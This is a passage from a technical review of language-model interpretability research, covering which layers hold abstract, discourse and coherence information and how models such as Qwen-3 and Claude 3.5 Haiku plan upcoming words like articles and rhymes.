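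In the language models, the layer that best predicted the brain scans was 40–70% of the way up the stack, and was usually the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension or one next to it. Across the layers within each model, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and accuracy on the brain scans was at least 0.82 in five of the six models, but only 0.33 in the smallest Pythia. Next-word prediction explained the results much less well, because it was always best at the last layer.

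High dimension alone doesn't make a layer match brain scans well. Random features of the same words had a higher dimension than the models' layers, but their correlation with the scans was only about 0.04, compared with more than 0.1 for the best layers. Fine-tuning one speech model to predict brain scans raised both its dimension and the amount of semantic information that probes could read from it. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello conclude that high dimension is a symptom of rich linguistic features and doesn't cause the match.

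The location of the effect in the brain supports this. A layer's dimension tracked how accurately it predicted brain activity in most areas that process language, but not near the primary auditory cortex, which handles low-level sound. Still, a regression can use any feature in a hidden state, and dimension doesn't reveal which. The study makes it unlikely that the middle layers match the brain because they are good at predicting words, but it doesn't identify the abstract content the two supposedly share.

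### Using middle layers for other tasks

Engineers often use hidden states as inputs for tasks such as sorting texts by topic. If the middle layers hold the most general description of a text, they should work best for these tasks. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks involving classification, clustering and ranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

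Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The best depth was always between 50% and 70%, near 70% for Qwen3 and near 50% for the other two families. But this range applies to a vector from inside the layer, the rescaled one that enters the feed-forward block. The hidden state at the same depth was much less useful, as these results show:

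| Model | Last hidden state, accuracy (%) | Hidden state at 60% depth | Rescaled vector at 60% depth | Best location found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

The last three columns give the difference from the last hidden state in percentage points. Rescaling adds no information about the text, so a good part of the gain probably comes from a more convenient format. For example, rescaling stops tokens with very long vectors from dominating an average over tokens.

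Success on these tasks also doesn't establish that a layer's representations are abstract, since a classifier can often recognise a text's topic from a few words. Even word frequency, which is hardly abstract, was never easiest to read at the last layer in Tikhomirova and Wulff's study. The middle layers may do better simply because the last ones have specialised in predicting the next token. Odonnat and colleagues found support for this explanation in an image model, which they tested on images unlike those in its training data. Intermediate layers gave the best results before the model was fine-tuned on the new task, but afterwards accuracy rose all the way to the last layer.

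### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Except at the ends of the stack, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that the order of neighbouring middle layers doesn't matter much.

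Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements from other model families and proposed four stages.

In the first stage, detokenization, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention heads in the early layers focus on nearby tokens, and one head in Pythia 2.8B carries information from the first pieces of a word to its last. This agrees with Busigin and Pinter's findings on split words. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left its predictions very uncertain. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Later layers may fail without it because they can't work with raw embeddings, so the damage doesn't show that joining tokens is a separate stage.

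In the next stage, called feature engineering, the model computes properties of the text. Linear probes for the sense of an ambiguous word improve through the early layers and are most accurate in the middle ones. The logit lens still gives very uncertain predictions at this stage. Deleting a single middle layer does little damage.

The output of the logit lens approaches the model's final prediction from around the midpoint, in the stage the paper calls prediction ensembling. "Prediction neurons" also become common in the feed-forward blocks. Each raises the logits of a particular set of tokens, and many contribute to one prediction. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used several prediction neurons did better than probes that used one.

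The last stage is residual sharpening. Near the top, "suppression neurons", which lower the logits of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. The feed-forward blocks also make larger changes, and deleting these layers again does serious damage. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

Models tolerate deletions on both sides of the midpoint, so deletion damage distinguishes only the two ends of the stack. The evidence for a border between feature engineering and prediction ensembling comes from neuron counts and the logit lens. Cheng and Antonello used the tuned lens, which allows for differences in format between layers. In OPT 1.3B, predictions began to improve sharply at layer 17, the layer that also best predicted brain scans, while in Pythia the change was more gradual. Lad and colleagues say that the borders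 are approximate and that one layer may take part in several stages.

### Measuring a layer's importance

The tolerance for deletion also depends on what researchers measure. A common shortcut is to compare the vectors that enter and leave a layer:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \cos(h^{l-1}, h^{l})$$

A layer can be essential even if it barely changes the direction of the hidden state, because later layers can amplify a small change. Such a layer gets a score near zero, and researchers have taken this to mean that it is unimportant. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that this conclusion can be completely wrong. They construct transformers with perfect accuracy in which removing the layer with the lowest score reduces accuracy to zero.

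Real models show a milder version of this mismatch. Layer 16 of OLMo has a low score, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues recommend measuring a layer's relevance as the fraction of above-chance accuracy lost by removing it. If accuracy falls from 80% to 50% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%, the margin above chance shrinks from 55 points to 25, and the layer's relevance is $1 - 25/55 \approx 0.55$.

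By this measure, a layer's importance varies greatly between tasks. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced its accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming one. Lad and colleagues' main measurements used ordinary text, where many next tokens are easy to predict. Their results show that no single middle layer is essential for most such predictions, but a few middle layers may be essential for harder tasks.

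### Architecture and training

If stages are a general feature of language models, they should appear in the same order in different architectures, though not necessarily at the same depth. OPT's late high-dimensional phase is consistent with this. OPT was the only one of the five models without rotary position encoding, and Busigin and Pinter found that models with learned position vectors also assemble words later. The delay may have the same cause, though one model is little evidence.

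The type of training seems to matter more. Skean and colleagues found no strong compression in BERT and a much flatter curve in Mamba, a decoder without attention. In most image models, performance rose steadily up to the last layer, but in one that predicts image patches in sequence, it peaked in the middle. Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next element produces the pattern. That can't explain all of it, because BERT is trained on a different task and its intermediate layers also outperform its last layer.

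Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, treated the main directions of the hidden states at each layer as one point on a path and measured where each model's path bends most. The sharpest bend came, on average, at 56% of the depth in encoders trained to represent texts for search and comparison, at 78% in ordinary language models, and at 89% in decoders adapted for the same purpose as the encoders. By this measure, the biggest change of direction in a decoder comes well after the middle.

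### Does the second half compute anything new?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested whether later layers build on earlier results or only adjust the prediction. Most of its experiments ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school mathematics problems. Around the middle of the stack, the layers' contributions became much smaller relative to the hidden state and went from mostly cancelling what was already there to mostly strengthening it.

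In the most informative experiment, researchers skipped one layer at earlier tokens only and measured the effect on later tokens. The effect was large for layers in the first half and almost absent for those in the second half, except for a few at the very top. But when they skipped layers at every token, those in the second half mattered about as much for the current prediction as those in the first. The logit lens predictions also began to match the final prediction at about the depth where the effect on later tokens faded.

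Csordás and colleagues found that the layers that influenced later tokens had about the same average depth for easy and difficult mathematics questions, and for questions that required more or fewer steps. They also trained linear maps between the layers of a shallower and a deeper Qwen model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers.

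*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division. On multiple-choice questions, models narrowed the prediction to the valid options in the first half of their layers and settled on an answer in the second half. Bogdan's two peaks for relations and analogies in another 80-layer Llama model were also in the first half.

These experiments are the best evidence that a decoder's layers begin to do different work near the middle of the stack. They show that computation at later tokens mostly relies on information from the first half, at least on this kind of problem. But choosing between valid answers may require new computation, even if no later token reads the result from the hidden states. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing layer 23 of Mistral, well into the second half, raised accuracy on a mathematics dataset by about 25% and lowered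 it on a programming dataset by about 6%, so the layer does something more specific than sharpening every prediction. The skipping experiment also kept the text fixed. When a model writes its own text, the second half helps to choose each token, and that token becomes input to the first layer at the next step.

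## Discourse relations and coherence

Two clauses can each make sense on their own but not together. For example, "Bob is hungry, so the canteen is closed" is odd because someone's hunger doesn't make a canteen close. To detect the problem, a model has to represent how the clauses connect as well as what each one means.

Connections of this kind are discourse relations, which also include contrast, example and sequence in time. They don't need a connective such as "but". Readers can take "Bob is hungry. The canteen is closed" as a contrast without one.

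Discourse relations tend to occur alongside several simpler properties. Related sentences often share a topic, but a menu and a fire regulation can both be about the canteen without having a discourse relation between them. Related sentences also often involve coreference, as between "Bob" and "he" in "Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen". But "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed" has a discourse relation without coreference. Coreference can also occur with no obvious relation, as in "Bob is hungry. He was born in Leeds". Finally, related passages are usually close together, and in McGovern and colleagues' sermon experiment, distance alone outperformed the probes.

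The prompts "Bob is hungry, so…" and "Bob is hungry, but…" control for most of this. The opening clause, topic and distance are the same, and only the connective determines whether "he goes to the canteen" or "the canteen is closed" fits better. Only the first continuation contains "he", but a fixed preference for coreference would favor it after both connectives. A model could still succeed by learning that bad news tends to follow "but", without using the fact that Bob is hungry.

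Similarly, a probe can detect a connective rather than the relation it signals. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on BERT's final layer to label words in the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*. The probe correctly identified 75% of the "causality" words in the test set, but the whole dataset had only 25 such words, and 17 of them were "for" or "therefore". The probe may have learned to recognise little more than these two words.

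### A completion task with swapped connectives

Miao and Kan built a large dataset around the contrast between "so" and "but". Each prompt lists two possible continuations, followed by an opening clause and a connective. The model has to complete the text with the continuation that fits.

They started from clause pairs that already had discourse labels. For each pair, they chose five connectives that signal other relations, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a continuation for each connective. In one original pair, an executive resigns but will stay on as a director and consultant. With "so" as the new connective, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the company faced leadership challenges afterwards. The dataset has 27,754 items from four collections, which use three frameworks for classifying relations.

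| Collection | Framework | Relations | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDTB | Penn Discourse Treebank | 13 | 11,843 |
| GDTB | Penn Discourse Treebank | 12 | 5,253 |
| GUM-RST | Rhetorical Structure Theory | 17 | 6,805 |
| SDRT | Segmented Discourse Representation Theory | 10 | 3,853 |

One of the researchers checked 40 items and judged all of them valid. However, GPT-4o-mini was instructed to make each relation as obvious as possible, for example by using negation for contrasts, so matching "but" with negative wording works as a shortcut more often than it would in ordinary text.

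The main experiments used GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model from 2019, which first needed fine-tuning. After it was trained to pick the real next clause over a mismatched one, its accuracy was still near chance, at 46% with original connectives and 58% with swapped ones. Fine-tuning on separate items from the completion task raised both to 80%.

### Edge attribution patching

Miao and Kan looked for the connections inside the model that make its answer depend on the connective. A connection, or edge, runs from one attention head or feed-forward block to a later one. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, a later component receives the sum of all earlier outputs. A researcher can replace one term of that sum for one receiving component and leave everything else unchanged.

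Suppose the model is processing the "but" prompt, and the researcher replaces what passes along edge $e$ with what passed along it in the "so" prompt. If $L$ is the logit of the "so" answer minus the logit of the "but" answer, the effect of the edge is

$$g(e) = L(x_{\text{but}} \mid e \leftarrow e_{\text{so}}) - L(x_{\text{but}})$$

Running the model again for every edge takes a long time. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect instead:

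$$g(e) \approx (z_u^{\text{so}} - z_u^{\text{but}})^\top\, \nabla_v L(x_{\text{but}})$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of the sending component $u$, and the gradient $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which $L$ changes with each number in the input to the receiving component $v$. If the output changes by $(0.5, -0.2)$ and the gradient is $(2, 1)$, the estimated effect is $0.5 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.8$. Estimating the effects of all edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which made the search about a thousand times faster. The estimate is exact only if $L$ changes linearly between the two outputs, so it can be wrong when the change is large.

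Miao and Kan averaged the estimates over 32 examples of each relation and ranked the edges by the size of their effect. They then patched the top edges together and measured faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta L_{\text{full}}}$$

Faithfulness is the logit difference between the "so" and "but" answers on the "but" prompt after patching, divided by the normal difference on the "so" prompt. It starts well below zero because the unpatched model assigns a higher logit to the "but" answer, and it reaches 100% when the two differences are equal.

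### What the discursive circuits contain

Miao and Kan's "discursive circuits" reached roughly 90% faithfulness on average across the 13 PDTB relations with about 200 edges, or 0.2% of the model's connections. The same number of random edges had almost no effect. A circuit for a different task, predicting "John" after "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to", levelled off at around 50% faithfulness, though it matched or beat the discursive circuits on two simple relations, "and" and "in other words".

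Because "Bob is hungry" is in both prompts, the circuit leaves out whatever the model computes from that clause alone. It covers the effects of the connective, including how the model combines the connective with the clause and selects an option. Any two of the 13 circuits shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 edges, and I suspect that many of the shared edges process the task's format rather than any particular relation.

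Circuits from PDTB also worked on the other collections, where 200 edges did nearly as well as circuits found on each collection's own items. The SDRT collection, chat from players of the board game Catan, was the hardest, with only 50% faithfulness after 100 edges. Miao and Kan suggest that the model may have one representation of discourse relations that the different frameworks describe in different terms. The evidence is limited, since every test used the same fine-tuned model, the same task format and the same model to write the new continuations.

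To study depth, Miao and Kan found separate circuits for synonyms, antonyms, negation, modal verbs such as "should", and coreference. The coreference prompts included "Lisa loves painting, and", with "she" as the correct next word. In the lower layers, the discursive circuits shared all their edges with these linguistic circuits. Edges found only in discursive circuits mostly started in layers 8 to 16 and ended in layers 10 to 20. Miao and Kan conclude that lower layers handle features such as word meaning and coreference, and that more abstract discourse information emerges in higher layers.

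This is plausible, but "discourse-only" here just means that an edge was not in any of five other circuits, so a sixth feature might account for some of these edges. The feature prompts are also much shorter than the completion prompts, so some middle-layer edges may carry information across a long prompt or compare the two options. Coreference is also not confined to the lower layers, since its circuit shares an edge between layers 19 and 21 with a discursive circuit.

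A smaller experiment tested relations without a connective, using pairs such as a young artist painting a canvas and a senior man updating his weather journal. Miao and Kan disrupted each circuit with values from an unrelated text. Disrupting the contrast circuits changed the model's output fastest, which they interpret as a bias towards reading such pairs as contrasts. The result could also arise because the contrast circuits contain edges that matter more for completing any text.

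GPT-2 large gave similar results with fewer edges, but it needed the same fine-tuning. GPT-2 medium couldn't do the task before fine-tuning, so the circuits may partly be a product of that training. The experiments show how a small model can learn to use connectives, but they are weaker evidence that the same layers would do this in a model that learned discourse relations from ordinary text.

### Stories that contradict themselves

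Coherence also depends on links between distant sentences. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested this with 25 pairs of short stories. Eighteen pairs came from a psychology study of reading, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from Claude. Mary orders a cheeseburger in both versions of the title story, but only one version establishes earlier that she is a vegetarian.

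The cheeseburger sentence is the same in both versions, so a probe on the hidden state at its last token can distinguish them only if attention has brought in information from earlier in the story. De Langis and colleagues trained linear probes at this token and at the last token of the story, and kept both versions of each story together when they split the data. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7.

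| Model | Probe at the breaking sentence (%) | Probe at the story's end (%) | Rating, coherent | Rating, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2 | 62.5 | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0 | 60.0 | 6.17 | 5.97 |

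Accuracy at the breaking sentence was at least 80% in every model and tended to be highest in the middle to upper layers. With only 50 stories, each story counts for two percentage points, so the exact layer of a peak is uncertain. By the end of the story, accuracy had fallen by 12 to 25 points.

De Langis and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this drop. The information may decay as the model processes more text, or it may stay at the breaking sentence, where later tokens can retrieve it through attention if needed.

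The architecture of a decoder supports a version of the second reading. Because of the causal mask, later text can't change the hidden states at the breaking sentence, so a probe there would work just as well after the story ends. The information can decay only in the sense that later tokens don't carry it forward. The story's last token also comes before any question about coherence, so the model may not have needed to retrieve the information yet. Bogdan's filler experiment showed that information about earlier text can reach a later token, though only at deeper layers.

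Whether models retrieve the contradiction when asked is less clear. Most gave the coherent and incoherent versions similar ratings. Llama 3.1 70B, whose ratings differed most between versions, also had one of the two best probe scores at the story's end, and de Langis and colleagues take this as support for the idea that weaker models lose access to the contradiction. But Qwen3 8B's ratings separated the versions better than Qwen2.5 72B's, even though its probe score was 19 points lower. A more direct test would be to copy hidden states at the sentence that creates the contradiction from the coherent version into the incoherent one and see whether the rating rises.

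The probes may also be detecting surprise rather than contradiction, and a surprising event can still be coherent. All six models assigned the breaking sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version, and this difference alone separated the versions with 69–88% accuracy. The probes did better when an event clashed with its setting, such as wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant, than when it clashed with a character's traits. Human readers took about the same time to read both kinds, so the models may be relying more on general knowledge of what is usual.

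### When attention retrieves the wrong event

If later tokens have to retrieve earlier events, they can also retrieve the wrong one. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, studied this with short Dutch texts about events that happen "again" or "too". In one set, every version ends with Megan again eating an apple. The earlier sentence varies:

| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | "Again ate an apple" | Surprisal of "apple" |
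|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | coherent | lowest |
| an apple | a pear | coherent | second lowest |
| a pear | an apple | incoherent | second highest |
| a pear | a pear | incoherent | highest |

Surprisal is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the word. All ten models followed this order. People also read the incoherent ending faster if the earlier text mentions an apple that Megan didn't eat, an effect psycholinguists call a coherence illusion.

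The difference between the last two rows may have a simpler cause in models, which tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt. The two middle rows are a better test because both mention one apple and one pear, and the apple is closer to the ending in the incoherent version. The models still gave "apple" a lower probability there, so they must have used some information about what Megan actually ate. In the texts with "too", the Dutch-only models gave the word about the same probability in the corresponding two versions.

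To find the attention heads involved, Takmaz and colleagues measured how widely each head spreads its attention at the word "again":

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the share of attention on earlier word $j$. A head that attends to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that attends equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In a Dutch GPT-2 medium, the heads that differed most between the last two rows were mainly in the upper half of the layers. In GPT-2 large they were spread over more of the layers, and in EuroLLM 9B the strongest differences were in the middle layers.

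Takmaz and colleagues then ablated the 25 heads in GPT-2 medium with the largest differences. The surprisal of "apple" changed in the three versions that had already mentioned an apple but not in the fourth. This is causal evidence that the heads help match a word to its earlier mention. It doesn't show that they check whether the earlier event took place, and heads that simply copy repeated words would give the same pattern. The effect partly carried over to a second set of "again" texts, but in the "too" texts surprisal changed in all versions.

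They also trained a probe on the final layer of GPT-2 medium to identify which of the four versions it was processing. The probe reached 72% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This figure is probably optimistic because it is the best test score over many rounds of training. The result also does not show which lower layers hold the information.

### Removing features that respond to stories

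Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested a broader property, which they call narrativity. They rated how story-like a text is by its characters, its sequence of events and the world it builds. In GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they selected sparse autoencoder features whose activation rose with these ratings. During generation, they subtracted the contribution of the selected features $S$ from each hidden state:

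$$h' = h - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is how active feature $j$ is, and $d_j$ is its direction. Removing the features made stories from Gemma and Llama much less story-like. In 78 of 90 comparisons, annotators judged Llama's output to be more of a story when random features were removed than when these features were. When Liu and colleagues removed only the features tied to characters, a request for a story about repairing a bicycle produced instructions instead.

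A text can be a story without being coherent, as the contradictory story about Mary's cheeseburger shows. A multiple-choice test of story endings comes closer to measuring coherence. On the English version, removing the features from Gemma lowered accuracy by 9.1 points more than removing random features did. In Llama, the difference was 6.4 points. This control is fairly weak, because Liu and colleagues matched the number of random features but not their layers or how active they were.

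The experiment removed features from all layers together, so it can't show where in the stack a model uses them. The automatic descriptions of the features do suggest where in the text to look. Many refer to characters or events, but one of the features most strongly correlated with narrativity in Gemma is described as "punctuation and sentence endings". This correlation could simply reflect a difference in punctuation between stories and other texts, or it could reflect what models store at the ends of sentences.

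### Full stops as a store of context

A full stop has little meaning of its own, but in a decoder it is the first token that can attend to the whole sentence. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reconstruct earlier text from a single token's hidden states. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. The method combines hidden states from all layers, so it doesn't show which layers hold this information.

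McCoy and colleagues compared depths in their experiments on full stops. For sentences with more varied structures than "cats chase dogs", a trained network could typically reconstruct the exact wording from the full stop's hidden state more than half the time. Their formula fitted these hidden states better when it described words by their order than by their grammatical roles. The full stop's hidden state therefore seems closer to a record of the words than to a summary of the sentence's meaning.

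The text can be reconstructed from the representations of punctuation tokens, but the model may not use the information stored there. When Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted punctuation from a long-context question-answering test, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 42.0% to 37.7%. Losing that information could explain the drop, but deleting punctuation also makes the text harder to parse and less like the model's training data.

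Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, intervened on the hidden states instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Gemma 2 2B on logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they set the states at full stops and question marks to zero to test whether the model needed them, then set all the other states to zero to test whether the punctuation states alone were enough.

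In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers, compared with one layer in DeepSeek and none in Gemma. The GPT-2 result partly reflects the position of the question mark, which alone was enough in the last five layers. Because the question comes at the end of the prompt, the question mark's state in a late layer would contain most of the answer even if punctuation had no special function.

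Swapping states between prompts gives better evidence about full stops. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the states of the words in the first sentence changed the answer in early layers but had much less effect in later ones. Swapping only the full stop's state worked best at layer 4, about where the effect of swapping the words fell. In DeepSeek, the full-stop swap gave the expected new answer about 60% of the time at layer 4 and about 20% at other layers. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the sentence's content moves to the full stop over the first few layers. In GPT-2, it then seems to move to the question mark around layer 7.

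Gemma showed almost no effect from swapping the full stop. Chauhan and colleagues speculate that GPT-2's short context window leads it to compress text, but the three models differ in many other ways. Full stops can clearly act as temporary storage in some models, but other models may not rely on them.

A curve over depth is therefore specific to the token position measured as well as the property. At layer 4 of these GPT-2 and DeepSeek models, patching the full stop would reveal the sentence's content, but a researcher who patched the words might conclude that the model had stopped using that content. In the story experiment, a contradiction was much harder to decode when the probe was moved from the sentence that introduced it to the end of the story, even though the hidden states at that sentence had not changed.

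### Evidence from larger models

The causal experiments on discourse relations and coherence used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the more detailed ones used GPT-2. The contradiction probing experiments included models with up to 72 billion parameters but didn't test whether the models use the information the probes detected. None of these experiments establishes which layers handle discourse in the most capable current models.

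Weak performance in small models is an especially poor guide to where stronger models process discourse relations. McGovern and colleagues asked models to find stories that illustrate the same proverb in different settings. Llama 3 models scored about 0.35 out of 1, whether the researchers probed their hidden states or prompted them for an answer, and probes scored about the same at every layer. When prompted, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82. They also scored about 0.90 on the rhetorical parallels that the Llama models could barely rank when prompted. Because the Llama models mostly failed the proverb task, their similar scores across layers don't show where a more successful model processes the relevant information, and the researchers had no access to the hidden states of GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

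The causal mask constrains larger decoders in the same way. What a model computes at an earlier sentence stays fixed, and later tokens can use it as long as attention can still reach that position. The specific layers in these experiments, such as layers 8 to 20 for discourse edges or layer 4 for full stops, were identified in small models, and researchers would have to test them again in larger ones.

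## What counts as a plan: tests with articles and rhymes

Hidden states can also contain information about words the model has not written yet. After "Bob is hungry, but the canteen", a probe might correctly predict that "closed" will come two tokens later. That wouldn't make "closed" a plan, because the sentence may simply be predictable.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen call planning "latent" when a model does it without writing the plan out. Their definition has two conditions. In forward planning, the model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word. In backward planning, that representation also causes the model to write preceding text that makes the word fit. Both conditions are causal, so a probe can't establish either.

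Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After "4", a probe could probably predict the later 10, because the hidden state contains the current number, which determines the later ones. But the model can produce each number from the one before, without working backwards from 10.

"The capital of Texas is Austin" is a harder case. A model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and if ablating that representation stops it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the forward condition is met. Backward planning would also require the representation of Austin to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow naturally whatever the capital was called.

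### "An" before "accountant"

Backward planning is easiest to test where grammar makes an earlier word depend on a later one. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to write the article before the noun. Of the 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an".

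A model that always writes "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. All five models got "a" right in more than 80% of cases, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did the same for "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", and the middle two did somewhat better on "an".

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder features to trace how the largest model predicts "an". Features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is", and they activate other features that raise the logit of "an". To find such planning features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features at "is" that directly raise the logit of the expected noun, or whose most strongly activating texts often contain it.

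Setting the planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an" when a model had chosen correctly, and multiplying them by five raised it sharply when a model had failed. Neither change made much difference when the right answer was "a", presumably because models write "a" by default. Zeroing randomly chosen active features occasionally did some harm, but boosting them didn't help.

Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed on "an" without it. When these models failed, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. They seem to have the mechanism but fail to activate it reliably.

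Most of the planning features' influence passes through intermediate features. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the direction for "accountant" might instead raise the logit of "an" directly, because it happens to resemble the output direction for "an". When they boosted or removed the planning features while keeping all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as it helped.

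The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, much like a word split into several tokens. A second task makes this less plausible. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" because the answer is 1. Removing and boosting the features for "1" had effects similar to those in the first task. Small models often wrote the wrong verb but the right number, as in "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb.

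The mechanism doesn't extend to every kind of agreement. In Spanish, where the model must choose "el" or "la" before a noun, planning features were rare and the interventions had little effect. In Chinese, a noun determines which measure word comes between it and a number. Swapping planning features between sentences produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, but the test used only ten sentences.

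### "Rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Choosing an article requires a model to look only a word or two ahead, whereas a rhyme can constrain a whole line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise, writing most of the line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

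Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated both. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers also traced "like" in the original line and found that the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. In this example, the representation meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

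To test the location of the plan, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", but "meadow" and "verdant" lead up to it. The lead-up is less convincing in a line about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

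The 70% figure covers only the last word of each line, so the evidence that the model adapts the rest of the line comes from a few examples. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) also notes that the study does not report the steering strength.

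Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, reports a similar finding for the newer Claude Opus 4.6. The method trains one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. For one couplet, the descriptions mention "rabbit" as the intended rhyme before Claude writes it. Like a probe, these descriptions show only what can be read from a hidden state.

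### Couplets and prose in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in Qwen-3 models, using 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It seemed to begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending became active, and attention heads then retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Boosting these features early in the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words sooner. Sometimes this produced several rhymes in one line, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

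To test for forward planning, researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and injected those of another couplet. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Given how often these models normally rhyme, this is good evidence that the features influence the couplet's last word.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen compared the wording before the rhyme in the original and steered lines. If the model had written the steered line to prepare for the new rhyme, its wording should make that rhyme easier to reach. They gave the model each line without its last word and steered it towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from both, although steering had changed the wording in the larger models. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there is no strong backward planning.

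This test may have missed a small advantage of the steered wording, because both conditions pushed the model to produce the new rhyme.

A minority of the couplets in the largest model did involve features for one particular upcoming word, and these tended to be couplets whose rhymes need some preparation, such as "night" in the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer models that were continuing simple children's stories from their openings. In one story, a girl on a walk originally saw a cat and followed it. When they boosted the feature for "night", she "saw a cat in the night". A feature for "dream" led to phrases such as "had a recurring dream".

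Larger models more often adapted the preceding words to the target word. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of outputs contained the target word, were coherent up to that point and used earlier wording that prepared for it. This preparation usually covered a short phrase rather than a sentence. Steering too strongly forced the word into places where it didn't fit.

### Steering 23 open models

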